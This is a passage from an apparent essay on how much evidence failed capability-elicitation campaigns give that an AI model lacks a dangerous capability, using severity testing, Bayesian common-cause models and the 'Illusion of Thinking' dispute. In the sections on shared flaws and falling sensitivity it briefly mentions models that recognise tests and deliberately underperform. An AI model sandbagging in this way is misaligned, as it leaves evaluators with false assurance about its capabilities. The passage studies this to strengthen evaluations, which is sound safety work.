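Their example is a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. The score fits the claim that the student has mastered the material, and a student who hadn't would rarely score so high. On an easy exam, the same score would meet only the first condition. The ten failures in the invented network test fit the claim that the model can't break in, so they also meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on what a capable model would have done in the same test.

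*Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (Rubin, 2025) describes Popper's formula for severity, which divides the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. The result is high when the evidence would be surprising unless the hypothesis were true. Mayo's severity depends instead on how often the whole testing procedure, including the choice of what to report, would mislead. If evaluators try ten prompts and report only those that failed to elicit the capability, Popper's formula gives the same value as if they had planned to use only those prompts, but Mayo's severity is lower.

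### "No evidence of risk"

One of the first cases that led Mayo to these ideas was a dispute over whether formaldehyde causes cancer in people, which she describes in *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk* (1988). In 1981, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended making the chemical a priority, largely because exposed rats had developed nasal cancer. After a change of administration, a new official reassessed the same data, gave more weight to studies of exposed workers that had found no significant increase in cancer, and concluded that the risk to people could be low. The agency reversed its position that September.

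Defenders of the reversal cited a study of workers at the chemical company Du Pont. The study had found no significant increase in cancer death rates among exposed workers, and Du Pont concluded that their rates were no higher than those of other workers. The table shows what the study could have detected.

| Cancer | Cases | Chance of detecting a doubling of the odds | Increase it had an 80% chance of detecting |
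|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 181 | 37% | 2.9-fold |
| Pharynx | 7 | 4% | 57.5-fold |
| Larynx | 8 | 4% | 42.5-fold |

If a fire alarm probably wouldn't sound even in a bad fire, its silence is no reason to think there is no fire. For the same reason, Mayo argues, the study did not support the claim that exposure left the risk unchanged. It did give fairly good grounds to say that exposure raised the odds of cancer of the larynx less than 42-fold, but that limit was too high to reassure the workers. The EPA made formaldehyde a priority chemical in 1985, after criticism of the agency's reasoning.

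Mayo accepts that how much risk to tolerate depends on values, but people with opposite views about regulation can still agree on which increases in risk a study can rule out, because that is a question of fact. A developer and its critics could likewise agree on what a hundred failed attempts to elicit a capability rule out before they argue about what is safe enough to release.

The same negative result can support one claim well and another badly. Mayo and Spanos imagine a test of whether an average, such as the concentration of lead in people's blood, is above 12. The sample average is 12.3, just too low to be statistically significant. If the true average were 12.1, the sample average would be above 12.3 only 16% of the time, so the claim that the true average is at most 12.1 passes with a severity of 16%. The claim that it is at most 13 passes with a severity of more than 99.9%.

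### The severity of a series of failures

To apply this to a capability test, let p be the model's success rate and suppose it fails n independent attempts. The claim is that p is below some level p₁. Zero successes agree with that claim as well as any result could, so a result that agreed with it less well would contain at least one success. If the claim is false, p is p₁ or higher, and the chance of at least one success is lowest when p is exactly p₁. Taking this worst case gives:

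severity of "p is below p₁" = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n

| Claim | After 10 failures | After 100 failures | After 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is below 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| p is below 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| p is below 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| p is below 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A hundred failures are therefore good evidence that the model succeeds less than 3% of the time, but very poor evidence that it succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. The claim that it never succeeds has a severity of zero after any number of failures, because the true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero without being zero.

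The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p₁ at which the severity is 95%. After a hundred failures, that value is 3%. Mayo and Spanos complain that a confidence interval treats all the values inside it alike. A reader who sees only "0% to 3%" can't tell that the data modestly support a rate below 1% and barely support a rate below 0.1%.

Severity is also closely related to power, which here means the chance that the test would detect a success rate of p₁. Evaluators calculate power before they see the results, and severity afterwards. If a single success ends the test, the only negative result is zero successes, so power and severity are equal. They can differ in the 473-attempt test described earlier, which clears a model that succeeds at most once. That test's power to detect a success rate of 1% is 95%. If the model succeeds once, the severity of "p is below 1%" is also 95%, but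 if it never succeeds, the severity is 99%.

### When the number of attempts makes no difference

Suppose a model needs a certain program to get into the invented network, and the testers forgot to install it. After 100 failures, the formula still gives a severity of 95% for the claim that the model succeeds in less than 3% of attempts without the program. But the severity is zero for the claim that it would succeed in less than 3% of attempts with the program, because even a model that always succeeded with the program would have failed all 100 attempts without it. The severity of that second claim would still be zero after 100,000 failures.

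A missing tool can hide a model's capability. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested versions of the open model Qwen3 on predicting the next step in increasingly deep problems. Without tools, both versions that reason at length before answering fell towards chance on the deepest problems. When they could run code, the smaller one remained highly accurate and the larger one was nearly perfect. More attempts without tools would have given stronger evidence that the models fail without them, but would not have shown how well they perform with code.

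Rubin explains that severity, in Mayo's account, requires more than low error rates. The error rates must also be relevant to the claim, and the assumptions behind the calculation must roughly hold. A Bayesian who suspects a missing tool can lower q, the estimated chance that the campaign would have revealed the capability, and continue calculating. A severe tester would say that the wider claim hasn't passed until someone has checked for the tool.

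### Questions for any claim of inability

These requirements suggest six questions for anyone who reads that a model can't do something:

- What success rate does the claim rule out, and under what conditions?
- Could anyone have passed the test?
- Could a capable model have shown the ability with the tools, time and answer format it had?
- Did the scoring distinguish inability from refusing, stopping early or breaking a formatting rule?
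- If the claim were false, how probable is it that the evaluators would have seen at least one success?
- What else did the evaluators try, and did they choose the claim before or after seeing the results?

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) draws a similar method from the theory of psychological testing. Researchers should state the conclusion they want to draw from a score, list what must be true for it to follow, gather evidence on each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The paper discusses a challenge to predict how young people's lives would turn out. Every model did badly, which led some researchers to ask whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that this conclusion would require ruling out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the young people.

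### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which made one of the most widely discussed claims that AI models cannot do something. They tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and the open model DeepSeek-R1. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

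Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and they concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". If all 25 samples fail, the claim that the success rate is below 11% has a severity of 95%, but the claim that it is below 1% has a severity of only 22%. The dispute that followed, however, was mostly about whether a capable model could have passed.

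*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A perfect solver would have scored zero on those puzzles, so they had no severity as tests of reasoning. Apple's revised paper leaves them out. It adds that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so the objection removes only part of the evidence.

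Lawsen also argues that the models hit limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs fits within the 64,000-token limit, but one for 13 does not. Apple's team removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. However, the models had begun to fail at about eight discs, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to save space.

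*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) later tested the output-limit explanation more directly. It asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. If answer length had been the only obstacle, this should have removed it, but the model still had trouble at about eight discs. Ten trials at each size are too few to show that success is very rare, but they are good evidence that length was not the whole problem for this model.

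The failures could also come from small mistakes that add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would complete all 255 moves for eight discs only 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten discs about three times in 100,000. A score near zero on a large puzzle is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the method. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. An error rate of 0.2% per move would explain that, but the model would then also solve the eight-disc puzzle about 60% of the time. Apple's team also put the solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same point. So the models seem to have had trouble carrying out a long procedure even when they were given it.

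The answer changes if the model may write a program. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for code that would print the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from too few trials for a precise estimate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, and that they meant to test reasoning without tools. That is a fair defence of their claim about unaided reasoning. But when the paper is cited as evidence that AI agents can't complete long tasks, its Tower of Hanoi results have almost no severity, because an agent can usually write and run code.

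The broadest conclusion, that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning, is also poorly tested. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, and their River Crossing result did not hold for another model of the same year. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, the kind on which the models Shojaee and colleagues tested had failed at three pairs. It also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, though a boat that size makes the puzzle easy however many pairs there are. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat.

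### Does severity neglect base rates?

Critics of severity, including Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein, object that a claim can pass a severe test and still probably be false. Suppose 99% of models of a certain kind have a capability, and a test detects it in 95% of the models that have it and never in one that lacks it. If the test doesn't detect the capability in one of these models, the claim that the model lacks it has passed with a severity of 95%. Yet the probability that the claim is true is only about 17%, because about 83% of the models in which the test detects nothing do have the capability.

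Mayo (2018) argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that being probable and being well tested are different goals, which people can pursue in different contexts. A claim may be probable and still "terribly tested by these data". Mayo and Spanos add that a criterion that conflicts with severity measures something else and serves the severe tester's purpose less well. Mayo (2025) explains in *Severe Testing* that the method normally uses no prior because it treats the success rate as fixed but unknown. The exception is when the rate itself varies with a known frequency. The figure of 99 in 100 might be such a case, but developers rarely have anything like it for a new model.

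This is a good answer to the charge that severity gives the wrong number, because severity was never meant to be the probability that a claim is true. But it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the model. A developer who ignored a known base rate would treat a model as safe when it had an 83% chance of being dangerous.

### Does it matter what might have happened?

Severity depends on results that the evaluators could have seen but didn't. Many Bayesians reject this because they accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence about a success rate depends only on how probable the observed results would be under each possible rate.

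When a model never succeeds, the two sides use the same number. The probability of n failures is (1 − p₁)^n times as high if the success rate is p₁ as it is if the rate is zero, and the severity of the claim that the rate is below p₁ is one minus that ratio. The two sides can disagree once there is a success. Suppose two teams each record one success in 473 attempts. The first team planned 473 attempts from the start. The second planned 299 and extended the test after seeing the success, which, as explained earlier, raises the chance of error. The claim that the rate is below 1% has a severity of 95% for the first team and 92% for the second. Under the likelihood principle, both teams have the same evidence.

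Mayo replies that a method that ignores how the data came about can credit a claim with strong evidence when little has been done to rule out its flaws. Mayo cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did". After ten failures on the network test, for example, evaluators could search the log for a pattern and conclude that the model can't combine a network scan with a stolen password. The claim would fit the log because they took it from the log, but no test so far could have shown it to be false. A Bayesian would say that a claim constructed to fit the data in this way deserves a low prior. Mayo's rule has the practical advantage of pointing to the remedy, which is to run a new test in which a model that can combine the two probably would.

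### A weak test of a model that everyone expects to fail

The two approaches differ most visibly when expectations are strong and the test is poor. Suppose a developer has a small, old model that everyone thinks has only a 0.1% chance of being able to break into a company network. Evaluators run a hasty test that would detect this capability only 5% of the time if the model had it, and the model fails to break in.

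A Bayesian lowers the probability of the capability from 0.1% to 0.095% and says the model almost certainly can't break in. A severe tester says the claim has passed with a severity of only 5%, so the campaign provides no good evidence for it. They agree on the arithmetic and that the campaign changed almost nothing. But the Bayesian accepts the claim because of what people knew beforehand, while the severe tester judges it by how well this campaign tested it.

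If a campaign has a 99% chance of detecting the capability when it is present, its severity is 99% on Mayo's account. But Popper's ratio would be only about 1.001 (1 means no support at all) if the model is weak, because it was expected to fail anyway. Mayo's version suits capability testing better, since a test's thoroughness doesn't depend on how likely the model was to have the capability.

The Bayesian is right about the decision on this one model, and an expensive campaign would probably be a waste. The severe tester's complaint matters more if the developer keeps testing new models the same way. If the next five models all had the capability, there would be a 77% chance that five independent campaigns this weak would all miss it, leaving the developer with no reason to revise its expectations.

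## Why repeated negative results add less than they seem to

Several failed campaigns can together be strong evidence that a capability is absent, even if each is weak evidence alone, when the campaigns are independent. Suppose five teams each test whether a model can break into a small company network, and none gets it to do so. Each team had a 50% chance of finding the capability if the model has it (a detection probability, q, of 0.5), and none would have mistaken an incapable model for a capable one. If the campaigns were independent, all five would miss a capable model only once in 32 times. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the capability would lower that to 3%.

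That figure is right only if the teams' failures are independent. If all five teams used the same scaffold, and it deleted a password the model needed, a capable model would fail every campaign for the same reason, and the last four failures would add no evidence beyond the first.

### A flaw that every campaign shares

Engineers call such a flaw a common cause of failure. Let b be the probability that the campaigns share a flaw that makes all of them miss the capability, given that the model has it. Without the flaw, each campaign finds the capability with probability q, independently of the others. A capable model can then fail all n campaigns because the flaw is present, or because the method works and every campaign happens to miss. An incapable model always fails, since there are no false positives. The likelihood ratio of n failures is therefore:

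b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the ratio never falls below b. The table shows the probability that the model has the capability, assuming a prior probability of 50% and q = 0.5.

| Failed campaigns | No shared flaw | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 37.5% | 43% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 29% | 38% |
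| 5 | 3.0% | 7.4% | 18.4% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 16.7% | 33% |
| Any larger number | Falls towards 0% | At least 4.8% | At least 16.7% | At least 33% |

If there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw, even a thousand more failures would not lower the reader's estimate that the capability is present to the 3% that the simple calculation gives after five failures.

The failures should also make the evaluators doubt their method. If the model does have the capability, five failures raise the chance that the method is flawed from 20% to 89%, because a single flaw is a much likelier explanation than five unlucky misses. A sixth campaign would then have only about a 6% chance of finding the capability, compared with 40% for the first, so its failure would add almost no evidence. If the evaluators don't know whether the model is capable, and a flaw is initially equally likely either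 way, the chance of a flaw rises only from 20% to 33%, since the model may be unable to do the task.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) derives the same formula for a computer test of whether a number is prime. Each round catches a non-prime number at least 75% of the time, so the chance that one passes 64 rounds should be at most 2^−128. But a stray memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number as prime. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion, which is more than 2^80 times the intended risk. After about 25 rounds, further rounds make practically no difference. Error-correcting memory does help, because it lowers b.

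### When nobody knows how good the method is

A method may have no fatal flaw and still be much worse than its users think. When several campaigns share the same unknown q, the spread of its possible values matters as well as their mean. In the earlier example of a scaffold that might not suit the task, q was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.05, for a mean of 0.475. Failures in five independent campaigns, each with a q of 0.475, would lower a 50% prior that the capability is present to 4%. If all five campaigns use this one scaffold, their failures lower it only to 28%, because the scaffold may well be unsuitable, and an unsuitable scaffold would usually fail all five times even if the capability were present.

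Evaluators who know nothing about their method might treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that n campaigns all miss a capable model is then the average of (1 − q)^n over those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 1)

Let q be the chance that each campaign finds the capability if the model has it. If evaluators consider every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that ten campaigns all miss a capability the model has is 1/11, or about 9%. If they know that q is 0.5, the probability is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Starting from 50%, ten failures lower the probability that the model has the capability to 8.3% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, although one failure lowers it to 33% in both. Getting down to 5% takes 18 failures when q is unknown and five when it is 0.5. When q is unknown, further failures keep lowering the probability toward zero,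 because the evaluators gave no weight to a q of exactly zero, but the decline becomes very slow. After ten failures, an eleventh campaign has only a one in twelve chance of finding the capability if the model has it.

Negative results from several teams add less evidence than they would if the teams' failures were independent, because a capability that one team finds hard to elicit is likely to be hard for the others. Designers of safety-critical software face a similar problem when they have several teams write different programs for the same job, so that if one program fails, another may still work. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, accept that this improves dependability but call it unrealistic to assume that the programs fail independently.

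### What campaigns have in common

Teams that use the same public benchmark inherit its faults. InterCode lacked software packages that agents tried to use, so every team that ran it unmodified probably got scores that were too low. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a suite includes different versions of one task.

Separate evaluations can also share the same token budget. AISI's long-running cyber comparisons, the Cybench test that Dubois and colleagues describe, and the international joint testing exercise all use a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI has seen no model complete The Last Ones with a budget that small, so repeated campaigns with that cap would probably all have failed on it, whichever team ran them.

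Evaluators may also have the same limits on access. If outside evaluators can query only the public version of a model, they all get the same refusals, and none of them can train it further.

Shared beliefs about what works may be the hardest cause to notice. In Che and colleagues' experiment, five prompt searches recovered almost none of a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, but modifying the model brought most of it back. All five searches relied on the assumption that the right prompt would be enough, so counting them as five separate negative results would have overstated the evidence that the knowledge was gone.

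Several of these limits may occur together. Gringras and Salahshoor compare the safeguards against a mistaken claim that "AI can't do X" to slices of Swiss cheese. A strong model, good tools or a better scaffold could each prevent the mistake, unless the holes line up. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that tight budgets, limited access and reporting constraints might make the safeguards fail together, but they did not test this. A model that recognises tests and does less than it can would be another shared cause. This is hard to rule out because *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of such awareness were mostly unrelated across 37 open models.

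### Is varied evidence always better?

The obvious remedy is to vary the campaigns. This relies on what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis has exceptions.

In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives its reports at random. A random instrument is likely to give conflicting reports sooner or later, so two matching reports from one instrument make it more likely that the instrument is reliable. Sometimes this means that a second positive report supports the hypothesis more if it comes from the same instrument than if it comes from a new one. Suppose each instrument is 20% likely to be reliable and, if unreliable, gives a positive report 20% of the time.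 If the hypothesis starts at a probability of 50%, two positive reports from the same instrument raise it to 88%, while one each from two instruments raise it to 84%.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, argues that unreliable sources in science seldom err at random. In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment would have convinced nobody, because physicists suspected a systematic error that would have produced the same result again. The cause turned out to be a defect in the detector. In Claveau's model, where an unreliable source always errs in the same direction, a second report from the same source adds nothing, and two independent sources always give stronger support than one.

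Claveau's version fits capability campaigns much better. If the testers forget to install a program that the model needs, the model fails every time. Suppose each method has a 20% chance of being broken in this way and otherwise always gives the right answer. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability, two failures with the same method lower that to 17%, the same as one failure does, while two failures with independent methods lower it to 4%.

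Sources can also be partly independent. The ICARUS experiment, which could check OPERA's result, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector. When Claveau allowed for partial independence, a few exceptions to the thesis returned, but only where each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of independence is inconsistent, and shows that these exceptions disappear with a simpler one.

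Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found exceptions that are harder to dismiss. These can arise when the tests check different consequences of a hypothesis, even if the source is probably reliable. In one example, the source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report on the same consequence leaves it at 79%, but one on a different consequence lowers it to 67%. The two consequences would rarely both hold even if the hypothesis were true, so positive reports on both suggest that the source is biased. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

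Something similar could happen if evaluators tested a model on easy steps that most incapable models can also manage, such as listing the files in a folder. Failing one step might suggest that the model is weak, but several failures would suggest a broken scaffold. This can't happen when every campaign tests the dangerous task itself, because an incapable model always fails that task.

### Too many agreeing results

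In the common-cause model, extra failures eventually stop adding evidence. Gunn and colleagues show that, under slightly different assumptions, agreement can make a conclusion less likely. Their main example is a police line-up in which witness after witness identifies the same suspect. They assume that in an unbiased line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. There is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not.

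If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but it falls to 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen. In a fair line-up, nearly half the witnesses would fail to recognise even a guilty suspect, so thirteen identifications in a row would be very unlikely, whereas a biased line-up would produce them about a quarter of the time. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in an ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant whom every judge had found guilty.

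The effect depends on a working test sometimes giving the opposite answer, which in a capability campaign means a false-positive rate, f, above zero. In one of Kaur's illustrations, q is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so five independent failures have a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 59,000. Adding a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every campaign fail, whether or not the model is capable, changes this to about 1 in 59. For a reader who starts at 50%, the probability of the capability falls to a low of 1.5% after three failures, then rises to 1.7% after five, 2.7% after ten and 7% after twenty. It rises because working campaigns would produce a false positive about one time in ten, so twenty failures in a row suggest that the campaigns are flawed.

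If the evaluators verify every apparent success, f is close to zero and the probability levels off instead of rising. They should still record the false alarms they dismiss, because an occasional false alarm shows that the scoring software is running.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, reach a similar result for safety-critical software, where the reassuring evidence is a long series of runs without a failure. Failures often come in clusters, for instance when a self-driving car enters conditions that it handles badly. Software that fails in 10% of its runs, with a 99% chance that each failure is followed by another on the next run, would get through 100 runs without a failure about 81% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would do so about three times in 100,000.

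Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence in a piece of software that an assessor could justify, given the assessor's prior beliefs and the test results. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, this lower bound eventually falls as fault-free runs continue, so testing is futile. In some cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few faults. This can happen because a long clean record can fit bad software with clustered faults better than good software that fails occasionally.

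### Repetition that does help

Repeating a test adds the most evidence when the new campaign could succeed where earlier ones were bound to fail. Kaur defines an independent replication as rerunning the whole procedure from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. This rule works well for avoiding double counting within a campaign, but it doesn't remove causes of failure that the runs share. For example, a scaffold that loses a password will lose it again with a new operator.

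The next table compares ways to divide six failed campaigns among methods, again with q at 0.5 and a reader who starts at 50%. Each method independently has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw.

| Six failed campaigns | Probability of the capability |
|---|---|
| One method, six times | 17.5% |
| Two methods, three times each | 8.3% |
| Three methods, twice each | 6.0% |
| Six methods, once each | 4.5% |

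Most of the benefit comes from adding the second method. But if there is also a 5% chance that every method shares a flaw, such as a refusal that all the teams meet, the figure for three methods rises from 6% to 10%. Claveau and Grenier similarly point out that, in science generally, two research teams with different equipment may still share a flawed assumption or a publication bias.

After repeated failures with one method, even a weak alternative can be worth trying. After five failures, a sixth failure with the same method has a likelihood ratio of 0.94. A different method with a q of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.9 if it avoids the flaw, so its failure would be slightly stronger evidence. After a single failure, however, repeating the original method is still the better choice, because a second failure has a ratio of 0.67. Changing the method helped in the Naptime project, where GPT-4 Turbo did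 much better in one attempt with the new scaffold than in 20 with Meta's prompt.

A positive control tests an elicitation method on a model known to have the capability. If the method succeeds there, it is less likely to have a fatal flaw, meaning one that would make it miss the capability on every attempt. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, and three quarters of the possible flaws would also make it miss the capability in the control model. If the method finds the capability in the control model, the chance of a fatal flaw falls to about 6%. Five failures on the new model then lower a 50% prior that it has the capability to 8%. Without the control, no number of failures could have lowered it below 16.7%. Each method needs its own control, because success with one scaffold is not evidence that another works.

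The remaining quarter of the flaws affect only the new model, for example because it refuses a request that the control accepts. More controls of the same kind would not find these flaws, but reading the new model's transcripts might.

### Negative results on earlier models

Negative results from different models do not accumulate like repeated tests of one model, because likelihood ratios multiply only when they bear on the same claim. If a developer's last five models all failed a test, and a sixth then fails a campaign that had a 50% chance of missing the capability if it was present (q = 0.5), the probability that the sixth model has the capability falls from 50% to 33%. Six independent failed campaigns on that one model would have lowered it to 1.5%.

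Negative results from earlier models can still affect the prior for a new one, but a developer would also see a run of models without the capability before the first model that has it. The same elicitation campaign may also be less thorough for a newer model, which can gain more from a larger token budget.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's security features. Anthropic concluded that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

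A month later, Xiao and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. In 29 further cases it had gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards a full exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability "a step-change over previous frontier models". Several hundred attempts were good evidence that Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded under those conditions, and that finding may still be correct, but it did not help predict what the next model could do.

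Engineers use an old system's record to assess its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this practice is long-standing for mechanical systems but harder to justify for software. Relying on the old record requires some confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. That confidence usually comes from the new system being an improvement, but for dangerous capabilities an improvement weakens the argument, because a better model is more likely to be able to do the dangerous task.

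However, a new model's success can make an old model's failures more informative. Suppose five campaigns failed on last year's model, with a 20% chance that they shared a flaw, and this year's model then succeeds with the same scaffold and budget. If this evidence that the test can be passed lowers the chance of a shared flaw to 5%, the probability that last year's model had the capability falls from 18% to 7%. The drop would be smaller if the evaluators suspected a flaw that affects only weaker models, such as an answer format that the older model handled poorly.

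Readers of published research can easily mistake old negative results for current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about particular models. The median paper tested a model that was already behind the best one available by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test. If someone found ten such papers reporting that AI can't do a task, it might be that none of them had tested a current model.

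## Estimating how far true capability lies above the highest level shown

Testers usually have many tasks, arranged by difficulty, and the hardest one a model passes is a lower bound on its ability. In the invented network test, a model that finds the outdated file server has shown more ability than a model that can't list the files in a folder, even if both score 0 of 10. A developer choosing safeguards needs to know how far the model's true ability might be above this lower bound.

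### A formula for the gap

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, for example from 0 to 10. An AI model has a true level, y, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators see only the highest level at which a test showed a capability. Tests above y always fail, so there are no false positives. Below y, the tests have a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which they detect capabilities per level of the scale. It can be high on one part of the scale and low on another. The formula is:

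P(highest level shown is x or lower) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

The integral adds up the sensitivity between x and the true level. The more sensitive the tests in that range, the less likely it is that they all missed.

If r is the same everywhere, the chance that the gap between the true level and the highest level shown is larger than g is e^(−rg). Averaging over all possible gaps gives:

expected gap = (1 − e^(−ry)) / r

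This is close to 1/r if the scale is long enough.

| Sensitivity (r) | Chance that the tests covering one level detect an ability the model has | Expected gap, in levels | Gap exceeded only 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 63% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10 | 30 |

The last column is 3/r, which is the rule of three again, with sensitivity in place of the number of attempts. Adding it to the highest level shown gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the true level. When r is 0.1, 3/r is 30, so the bound can't rule out any level on a ten-level scale. A model at the top of that scale would show nothing 37% of the time.

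Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is usually hard to measure accurately. Positive controls at several levels would help. A flaw shared by the whole suite also makes large gaps more likely than the table shows. If r is 1 and there is a 20% chance that such a flaw hides capability at every level, the chance of a gap of more than three levels rises from 5% to 24%.

### When sensitivity drops near the dangerous level

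A test can reveal that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability only if the test's difficulty lies between that level and the model's true level. Tests of easier skills, however good, don't make this discovery more likely.

Suppose the dangerous level is 5, and evaluators have good tests (r = 1) up to level 4.5 but poor ones (r = 0.1) above it. A model whose true level is 7 would have an 82% chance of showing nothing at level 5 or above. With good tests at every level, that chance would be 14%. If a reader initially thought the model was as likely to be at level 7 as below level 5, the negative result would lower the probability of level 7 from 50% to 45% with the poor tests, or to 12% with the good ones.

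Bova and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a threshold at level 5 and a model that has reached level 10. The weaker of their two test suites fails to detect that the model has crossed the threshold just under 10% of the time if its sensitivity is constant, but 40% of the time if sensitivity falls to 0.1 from level 6 upwards. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but there are good reasons to expect sensitivity to drop. Tests of the most dangerous abilities can be difficult to build, competition leaves developers little time to build them, and more capable models may have reasons to underperform.

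If evaluators put all their effort into the hardest tests, they would get little warning as models approached the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests for severe dangers and tests for capabilities just above the level current models have shown.

### Why failing much easier tasks is stronger evidence

Failure on easier tests can still be strong evidence against a high level of capability. Suppose a model shows nothing above level 1 on the same uneven suite. A model at level 7 would produce this result only 2.4% of the time, because it would have to fail all the good tests between levels 1 and 4.5. For a reader who thought levels 1 and 7 equally likely, the probability of level 7 falls from 50% to 2.3%.

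The case for relying on a negative result is strongest when the model fails at basic steps. A model that can't write a working command probably can't come close to breaking into a company network, and a better scaffold is unlikely to be enough to change that.

Safety researchers use this reasoning in inability arguments, which claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). An indirect inability argument supports this claim by showing that the model lacks something the harmful task requires. For example, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) suggests that developers could argue that a model can't manipulate their employees because it lacks situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances), strategic planning or theory of mind (an understanding of what other people believe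 and want).

### An inability argument for cyberattacks

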